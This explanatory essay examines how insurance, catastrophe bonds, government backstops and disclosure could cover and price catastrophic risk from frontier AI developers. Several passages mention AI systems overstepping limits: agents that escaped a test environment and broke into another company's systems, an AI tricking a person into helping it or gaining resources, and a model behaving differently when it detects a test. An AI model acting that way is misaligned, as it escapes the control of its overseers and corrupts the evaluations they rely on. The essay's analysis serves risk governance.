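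Britain had faced the same problem earlier, when reinsurers withdrew from terrorism cover after Irish Republican Army bombs damaged the Baltic Exchange in 1992 and Bishopsgate in 1993. The government helped create Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer that collects premiums from insurers and has a Treasury guarantee if its own money runs out. Because insurers pay in advance, the cover is less of a subsidy than its American equivalent.

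Neither programme could do much to prevent attacks, since building owners and insurers do not control terrorists. AI developers have much more control over their models, so pricing their cover badly would miss a better chance to prevent losses. The existing programmes also would not cover an accident at an AI developer. Pool Re's cyber cover is for physical damage from terrorism, and the American programme's is for cyberattacks that the government certifies as terrorism.

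### One possible tower of cover

Insurers call a stack of coverage layers a tower. CSIS describes a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million of private cover beneath an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The tower shown below follows that pattern for an industry with five frontier developers, but its exact amounts are illustrative.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Share of a $60 billion loss |
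|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The responsible developer's insurers | $0.5 billion |
| $500 million–$1 billion | Catastrophe bond investors | $0.5 billion |
| $1–21 billion | All five developers, up to $4 billion each | $20 billion |
| $21–100 billion | The government | $39 billion |
| Above $100 billion | Nobody has promised to pay | – |

The developers' layer might fail because the disaster could ruin the companies that have to pay. If two of the five developers could not contribute, their layer would shrink to $12 billion and the government would owe $47 billion. Developers could put the $20 billion into a mutual in advance, but at an 8% cost of capital, that would cost them $1.6 billion a year.

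Under this layer, the developer that caused the disaster also pays no more than its rivals. Trout and colleagues describe an alternative, residual liability, in which the responsible developer pays as much as it can and the other developers pay the rest.

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes a three-tier system for the United States. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance would cover catastrophic ones. Developers would have to meet safety criteria to qualify, and the criteria could change with the technology.

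Stetler cites Price-Anderson as one precedent, but the nuclear industry's pool pays for catastrophes, whereas Stetler's would pay for routine losses. If the developers' pool in the table paid for routine losses instead, the government might owe $59 billion of the $60 billion loss rather than $39 billion. Private insurers also handle routine losses better than catastrophes, so a pool would add least by covering routine losses.

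### What would trigger an AI catastrophe bond

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, as some cyber insurers already do. They assume investors would lose 2% a year on average and want to receive 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350–500 million of cover, less than 1% of the $60 billion loss in the example. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years. At the same rates, replacing the developers' $20 billion layer with bonds would cost $2–2.8 billion a year.

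The hardest part is the trigger, the event that allows the developer to use the investors' collateral. Reti and Weil consider three kinds.

| Trigger | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages against the developer | Payment follows legal responsibility | Victims may wait for years |
| A measured event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Payment can be quick | The measurement may not match the harm |
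| Total losses from AI across the industry pass a threshold | Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible | Safe developers share the cost of others' failures |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is to define the event that triggers a bond's payout. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. A bond that paid whenever an AI broke into an outside company would have paid for this incident, even though CSIS reports no substantial real-world harm from it.

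A narrower trigger might miss a real disaster. One reader of Reti and Weil's proposal asked what would happen if an AI tricked a person into helping it, or if someone used AI to obtain a biological weapon and then released it. In either case, the AI itself might never cross the contract's threshold. An industry-wide trigger has a similar weakness, because someone must decide which losses AI caused.

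Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers. A measured event would move the collateral into escrow, and a court would later decide whether the developer was liable. This would avoid paying for a harmless incident, but the collateral would still be tied up for a long time while the court decided. If the decision took five years and investors wanted 5% a year for leaving their money in escrow, holding $500 million would cost $125 million, or a quarter of the bond.

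Reti and Weil note that investors who fear that AI companies' shares will all fall at once could bet against technology shares. Such bets would lose money if those shares kept rising, so investors might want a higher return on the bond.

### Whether anyone could collect after the worst disasters

Another reader objected that the worst catastrophes would leave "no courts, no measurement, no industry". This seems right about compensation, since even safe collateral such as government bonds would be worth little if the government had collapsed. Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

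The problem also affects the price of a bond before any disaster. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster that costs billions and a separate 0.5% chance of one that destroys organised society. Investors have reason to charge only for the first, because in the second they would lose everything whether or not they owned the bond. The price would then leave out a third of the total probability of disaster.

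Reti and Weil think the bonds would still help, because precautions against smaller catastrophes should also make extinction less likely. That is plausible for precautions such as better security, but a developer could also pay less for its bond by preventing only the accidents that the bond covers.

Weil has separately proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents connected with uninsurable ones. The developer would then pay for the larger risk before a disaster that could leave no courts to award damages. Trout objects that juries would have to guess how strong the connection was, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing accidents.

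Trout's own proposal would require developers of models above a certain size to pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk of disaster. In return, the government would cover losses that private insurers could not.

To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. For example, if they expected 10% of their colleagues to put the risk above 1%, but 25% did, those 25% would earn a bonus. In theory, an expert who believes that most others are honest does best by answering honestly.

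Developers would want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. Experts could still collude, or all be wrong in the same direction. Trout also says the method needs more testing.

### How a cheap backstop can make mispricing worse

A government that covers extreme losses without charging for the risk can remove a developer's last financial reason to prevent them. Suppose a developer faces a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, and would pay the first $1 billion while the government paid the rest. A precaution that costs $20 million a year would halve the chance, reducing the expected loss by $50 million a year. The developer would save only $1 million of that, so it would lose money by taking the precaution.

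| What the government charges | Yearly fee without the precaution | Yearly fee with it | Developer's total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $1 million |
| Flat fee | $98 million | $98 million | $1 million |
| Fee based on risk | $98 million | $49 million | $50 million |

Only the risk-based fee makes the precaution worth its cost to the developer. The flat fee covers the government's expected loss at first, but it gives the developer no more reason to be careful than free cover does.

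Refusing to create a backstop would not fully solve the problem. If the developer were worth $10 billion and had no insurance, the precaution would save its owners about $10 million a year, still less than its cost. Trout and colleagues add that a government cannot credibly promise to let an important industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help. Developers may therefore already have a free backstop, even though no law establishes one.

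A formal backstop at least lets the government ask for something in return, such as the security requirements, disclosure and premiums that Trout and colleagues suggest. They also propose that governments share summary scores from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which private insurers could not produce themselves. Trout would give the programme an expiry date or make private companies carry more of the risk over time.

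Some experts doubt a backstop is needed. CSIS reports that the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated AI insurance market to develop as cyber insurance did, and consider worries about insurability exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay and "thus would cost nothing". This argument leaves out the cost of extra risk-taking. In the example above, a developer with free cover skips a worthwhile precaution every year, even if the disaster never happens.

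CSIS wants private companies to pay first. It wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but introduce it in stages, because it thinks legislators need better data on losses before they can set the amounts. CSIS argues that the law should still specify in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. Otherwise, it warns, courts could spend the first decade deciding when the programme pays.

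## Whether insurance can carry safety information from AI developers

A mutual, a private insurer, or a government that charged developers for a backstop according to risk would need to know how dangerous the developers' models are. Developers know far more about this than anyone else. CSIS considers such information gaps the most basic obstacle to insuring AI, because insurers cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether their stated safety controls exist. Insurance might also help close the gap, since an insurer with money at stake has a reason to ask hard questions and can offer better terms for good answers.

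Safety information could travel through insurance by three routes.

| Route | Who learns what | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer informs its underwriter in private | The underwriter learns about tests, incidents and safeguards, and the public learns nothing | The developer chooses what to show, and insurers competing for its business may ask little |
| The premium and terms become public | Investors, customers and officials learn how the underwriter judged the developer, but not why | The price also depends on the cost of capital and the policy's terms |
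| Insurers require the same precautions of many clients | Each client learns what insurers believe prevents losses | Insurers may prefer precautions that win lawsuits to those that prevent harm |

### What a developer tells its underwriter

A developer is more likely to share an embarrassing test result with one underwriter, under a confidentiality agreement, than with the public. But the underwriter may still see only the results the developer selects. Suppose a developer tests a model in 20 batches of 100 runs, and the model does something dangerous in 2% of runs. There is a 94% chance that at least one batch contains no dangerous runs, so the developer could show the underwriter a clean batch without falsifying anything.

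Underwriters also face adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are most eager to buy. Suppose five developers each want $500 million of cover. Three have a 0.5% yearly chance of a claim for the full amount, and two have a 2% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge each at least $5.5 million, the average expected loss. The safer developers expect to lose only $2.5 million each, so they may go without cover. The insurer is then left with the two riskier developers and has to charge them at least $10 million each.

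A safer developer could avoid this by proving its safety. Once one does, the average expected loss of the other four rises to $6.25 million, which gives the next safer developer a stronger reason to disclose. If all three safer developers disclose, the insurer can infer that any developer staying silent is riskier. In theory, developers would then disclose voluntarily, provided the underwriter could check the evidence and they lost nothing by sharing it.

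In practice, AI developers could lose a lawsuit because of what they told their insurer, since plaintiffs may be able to obtain it. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how this has affected cyber insurance. The lawyers that insurers supply after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards the victim had in place, so even insurers' own claims data can lack reliable information about those safeguards.

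*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. That is plausible for a record of careful decisions, but a record of a warning that managers ignored would help people suing the developer. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer in that position might not want its insurer to have a copy of the warning.

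Some results are also too dangerous to share widely, such as details of how a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos, for example, included no insurers.

### What a public premium would show

Insurers do not usually publish what an individual company pays, so outsiders currently learn little about a developer's safety from its premiums. The bonds that Reti and Weil want developers to sponsor could change that, because the trade press reports the prices of such bonds.

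A published premium would be hard to interpret, because it depends on the return investors require on capital as well as on the developer's risk. Suppose a developer has a 2% yearly chance of a $500 million claim and pays a premium of $40 million: $10 million for the expected loss, $25 million for a 5% return on $500 million of capital, and $5 million for expenses. If the chance of a claim doubles while the return investors require falls to 3%, the premium is still $40 million, and the public sees no sign of the increased risk. This could easily happen in a soft market.

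Comparing premiums across developers would work better than following one developer's premium over time. If two developers bought identical cover on the same day and one paid $50 million while the other paid $40 million, the general cost of capital could not explain the difference. But large companies negotiate their own deductibles and exclusions, so outsiders would need to see the terms as well as the price. The price would also reflect only the losses the policy covers, so a developer with few routine lawsuits but a higher chance of a $60 billion disaster could pay less than its rivals for the first $500 million of cover.

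Publishing premiums could also encourage developers to hide incidents. Suppose a near miss shows that the yearly chance of a $500 million claim is 4%, and reporting it would raise the premium from $40 million to $50 million. A developer that hides the near miss saves $10 million a year. If there is a 40% chance that the insurer would discover the omission after a claim and refuse to pay, hiding it costs the developer an average of $8 million a year (4% × $500 million × 40%). Even with private premiums, the developer therefore gains $2 million a year on average by hiding the incident. It would have a much stronger reason to do so if customers could see the premium rise and might leave.

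Trout and colleagues suggest a more modest form of publicity, in which regulators collect aggregate figures on AI coverage, such as the number of policies, premiums and loss ratios. These figures would give no single developer a reason to hide anything, but they would not show which developers were safer. Exclusions have the same limitation, because an insurer that refuses to cover AI for any customer shows the public that it is worried, but not which companies are careful.

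### How requirements spread from one client to another

Insurers have often spread safety practices without publishing a price. CSIS notes that fire insurance underwriters founded America's National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that state and local governments have since written its model codes into law. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, standard in the 2010s.

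An insurer with several AI developers as clients could do something similar. If one client's agents escaped from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the insurer could require the others to check their test environments before it renewed their policies, without naming the first client or revealing its secrets. This is probably the most practical of the three routes, because the price of insurance doesn't have to be accurate or public for it to work.

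Competition weakens the incentive to find such precautions. Suppose an insurer could spend $5 million to develop a safety test that would save $2 million in claims at each of five developers. The test would save the industry $10 million, but if the insurer covers only one of the developers and its competitors copy the test, it recovers only $2 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses. The paper also notes that people can sometimes sue an insurer over its safety services, which discourages insurers from offering them.

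### The argument for regulation by insurance

Supporters of "regulation by insurance" hope that insurers will make developers safer as well as better understood. Insurance can also do the opposite by creating moral hazard, and Trout's article asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh it. The argument that they would do so for AI depends on four premises:

- developers face liability for the harm they cause;
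- insurers bear enough of the loss to care about preventing it;
- insurers can tell safer developers from riskier ones;
- developers change their behaviour in response to premiums and terms.

Trout finished the research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and received no money from the company for it.

### Developers face liability, but not for everything

A developer that is not liable for the harm it causes has no reason to buy liability insurance. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) therefore criticise the idea that insurance alone will make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

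Developers face some liability. Duball reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is not excused by the fact that its agents acted on their own. But the law is unsettled, and the European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that liability also loses its force once the damage exceeds what a developer and its insurer can pay.

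Even where AI developers are liable, the damages they pay can differ from the harm they cause. Suppose developer A has a 2% yearly chance of causing $500 million of damage and would lose the resulting lawsuits 90% of the time. Developer B has a 4% chance of causing the same damage but keeps few records and has better lawyers, so it would lose only 30% of the time. The expected claims are $9 million a year for A and $6 million for B. An insurer that priced both policies correctly would charge B less, even though B is twice as likely to cause the damage.

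An insurer can also find it cheaper to improve a client's legal defence than its safety. Trout considers this the most serious way that regulation by insurance can fail. If courts find a developer negligent only when it falls below industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer that the standard stay low. The insurer would bring developers that fall short up to the standard, but it might resist research that raised the standard.

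Trout's preferred remedy is liability without proof of fault. A later article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), gives the example of American employers, who became clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s. Their insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also improved in those years, so it is hard to know how much of the fall insurers caused.

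### Insurers have little at stake so far

OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, which is small compared with the losses its models could cause. CSIS says that Anthropic is paying its settlement with authors from its own money. Trout (2025) writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer could therefore cover a frontier developer yet have no money at stake in several of the disasters that worry safety researchers most.

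Insurers seem to try harder when they have more to lose. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Studies of pollution insurance similarly find that buying it sometimes increased frequent, minor pollution but reduced catastrophic accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, though tanks are much easier to inspect than AI models.

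Trout therefore wants governments to require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that no developer owns alone. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of such cover, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18–30 million a year, and $2 billion would cost $120–200 million if insurers would sell that much. Trout expects private supply to run out at around $500 million, so the developers would have to form a mutual or the government would have to make insurers share the risk.

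By contrast, Trout thinks that requiring many AI companies to buy about $100 million of general cover would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes, spread their attention over many small clients and wait for claims before working out what to charge.

### Whether insurers can recognise a safer developer

The strongest evidence against regulation by insurance comes from cyber insurance. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts in 2012 how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to improve security.

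They give several reasons. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers changed their methods. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used multi-factor authentication but not that it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. When insurers wanted to look more closely, brokers and clients pressed them to keep assessments light. Most insurers ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so customers learned that better security would save them little money.

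Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same for AI, because insurers have even less data, AI systems are harder to assess, and experts disagree on how to make them safe. They would rather governments require reports, audits and tests.

Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual form, and they agree on requiring a few precautions, including multi-factor authentication. Testing a live AI system by attacking it is also cheap compared with testing a nuclear plant. An insurer that cannot calculate the right discount for a precaution can still refuse to cover anyone who doesn't take it.

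The reply is convincing about minimum standards but less so about telling developers apart. An insurer can scan a company from outside for unpatched software, but no outside scan would show whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Trout accepts that AI companies have most of the relevant expertise and suggests that they lend engineers to a mutual. Those engineers would be judging their own employers or their employers' rivals.

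Trout also argues that cyber insurers have priced the market as a whole quite well, even if they misjudge individual customers. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, their loss ratio was only 32.4%. But NotPetya's insured losses fell mostly on other kinds of policy, so that figure is weak evidence that cyber insurers had charged enough for such an attack. Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which life insurers had allowed for in their prices but cyber insurers had not. The pandemic can only be part of the explanation, since CyberCube's staff saw ransomware claims rising in 2019.

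Insurers would learn from claims even more slowly with frontier developers, because there are so few of them. If five developers each had a 1% yearly chance of a very large claim, insurers would see one such claim every 20 years on average. Nobody could tell from so few claims whether an insurer had ranked the five developers correctly by risk.

### Whether developers respond to price

Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that even crude prices can help. Suppose an insurer charges every developer 0.1% of revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion pays $20 million, and spending $50 million on safety does not reduce its premium. But if its revenue doubles, its premium doubles too. Developers would pay more as they deployed their models more widely, which Trout hopes would restrain their race for customers.

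The argument is sound in principle, but a charge of 0.1% of revenue would hardly slow any developer down. To have much effect, the premium would have to include the cost of catastrophes, which insurers mostly exclude. The premium would also restrain a careful developer as much as a reckless one.

Discounts for individual precautions have a similar weakness. Suppose a developer could make a model safer by delaying its release for two weeks, but would lose $200 million in sales. Even if its insurer waived the entire $40 million premium, the developer would still be $160 million worse off. Discounts can therefore encourage cheap precautions, such as better records or tighter access controls, but not a long delay in a race with competitors.

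Refusing cover is a stronger threat, because a developer that lost its ordinary liability and cyber policies could lose customers. Trout (2025) describes these policies as practically a prerequisite for selling to large companies. But those companies want proof that the developer can pay ordinary claims, and few are likely to ask whether it has cover for a biological attack.

The richest developers could ignore the threat. Google and Microsoft already own captives, and Trout estimates that the largest technology companies could each pay $20 billion, about the most any company can insure. Their wealth also gives them some reason to prevent accidents of that size. But a captive that keeps all the risk gives outsiders no information. If it buys reinsurance, the reinsurer may ask the questions an independent insurer would have asked.

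### Standards and audits that already exist

AIUC has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and companies can have their products certified against it. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable was the first coding-agent platform to pass, and that certification comes with insurance underwritten at Lloyd's of London. In October 2026, AIUC and the American accountants' body AICPA launched a joint certification, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

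Linking a certificate to insurance has one clear advantage, since somebody loses money if a certified product fails. But outsiders can learn from a certificate only that a company met a minimum, so they can't distinguish a company that barely passed from one that did far better. AIUC also benefits when more companies seek certificates, which could tempt it to make the standard easier. And outsiders can learn little from a certificate for a product like Lovable's about the next frontier model a developer is training.

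Many of the people who promote these standards have a stake in them. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, disclose that Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC. Dattani is also on the board of METR, which tests AI models. Kvist is on the board of the Center for AI Safety and used to work at Anthropic. These ties suggest concern about safety as well as a commercial interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the longer report by Trout and colleagues, has authors from AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, though most of them do not necessarily endorse all of it.

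Frontier developers have promised audits of their own. A Reuters story, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on these dates with the White House in December 2026:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
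| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls on how models behave |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The dates come from an accord the companies signed in September. Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies' auditors have no deadline for finishing.

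The commitments Reuters describes do not require the companies to show the auditors' findings to insurers or the public. The companies will also choose the auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client that can replace them. Insurers could correct some of this by refusing to cover a developer unless they received the full report and could question the auditor. They would then get expert evidence without building their own team. But in a soft market, a competitor might offer the same cover without those conditions.

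### Disclosure rules and prediction markets

Governments could simply require developers to publish safety information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI companies to report their models' risks and their safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer it to SB 1047, an earlier state bill focused on liability, which the governor vetoed. They note that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A large developer could easily pay that, so the law depends on companies' willingness to report honestly.

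Trout also supports disclosure rules, including SB 53, because companies that cannot hide an incident have more reason to prevent the next one. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both want incident reports and think insurers will do badly without them. Schwarcz and Wolff warn against waiting for insurers to collect the data, as the United States did with cyberattacks. A 2002 California law required companies to report breaches of personal data, but Congress did not require critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks until 2022, and that rule had not taken effect when they wrote.

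To encourage honest reports, CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents modelled on the system American pilots use to report near misses. If insurers could not use such reports to raise a developer's premium, the developer would have less incentive to hide a near miss, but underwriters would lose some information they wanted.

A prediction market is another possible source. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a defined event happens by a certain date, so a price of 5 cents suggests a chance of about 5%. Trout (2025) thinks such markets might help a government set risk-based premiums but need considerable work first.

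Prediction markets can overprice rare events. Suppose an AI disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening this year, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 3 cents. A trader who sells the contract must set aside 97 cents to guarantee the payout, and earns 2.5 cents on average, a return of about 2.6%. If the money set aside earns no interest and government bonds pay 4%, the trader would earn more from bonds. The price can therefore stay at 3 cents, six times the true probability.

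A developer's employees know the most about its models, but the developer would probably forbid them to trade. Anyone able to cause the event could also profit from causing it.

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The underwriter can demand private evidence and loses money if it is wrong | Prices change about once a year and leave out excluded losses |
| Disclosure rules | They apply to every developer, including those that insure themselves | Nobody has to weigh the evidence, and penalties may be small |
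| Prediction markets | Prices can change within minutes, and nobody needs to buy insurance | Prices are unreliable for rare events, and traders cannot inspect a developer |

Compulsory reports, private disclosure and market prices would work better together than separately. An underwriter could start with the reports, ask the developer privately for what they omit, and ask again if a market price moves suddenly.

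### The minimum an underwriter would need

Trout and colleagues advise underwriters to ask about a customer's safeguards and governance. They also recommend performance tests, simulated attacks and, where suitable, chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. An underwriter assessing a frontier developer would need at least the following:

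| Data | What the underwriter could learn |
|---|---|
| Every model in use, including those only staff can use, and releases planned during the policy | Whether the risk could change before renewal |
| How much customers use each model, for what, and which actions it can take without approval | How many losses one fault could cause |
| A complete list of safety tests, with the number of runs and all failures | Whether the developer has shown only its best results |
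| Safeguards, and who can switch them off | Whether the tested model is as safe in daily use |
| Incidents and near misses, with the dates when staff discovered and reported them | How often things go wrong and how quickly managers hear about it |
| Protection against theft of the model | Whether criminals could obtain it without its safeguards |
| Pending lawsuits, and how contracts divide liability with customers | How much of any harm the developer would have to pay for |

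The developer should also have to report a major new model or a serious incident within days, because an annual form would soon be out of date. An insurer could check some answers by running its own unannounced tests on the models.

The underwriter does not need to see the most dangerous details. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify companies' claims about their AI. One of these could inspect a developer's biological weapons test results, for example, and tell the underwriter only how many the model failed, how serious the failures were and whether the safeguards stopped them.
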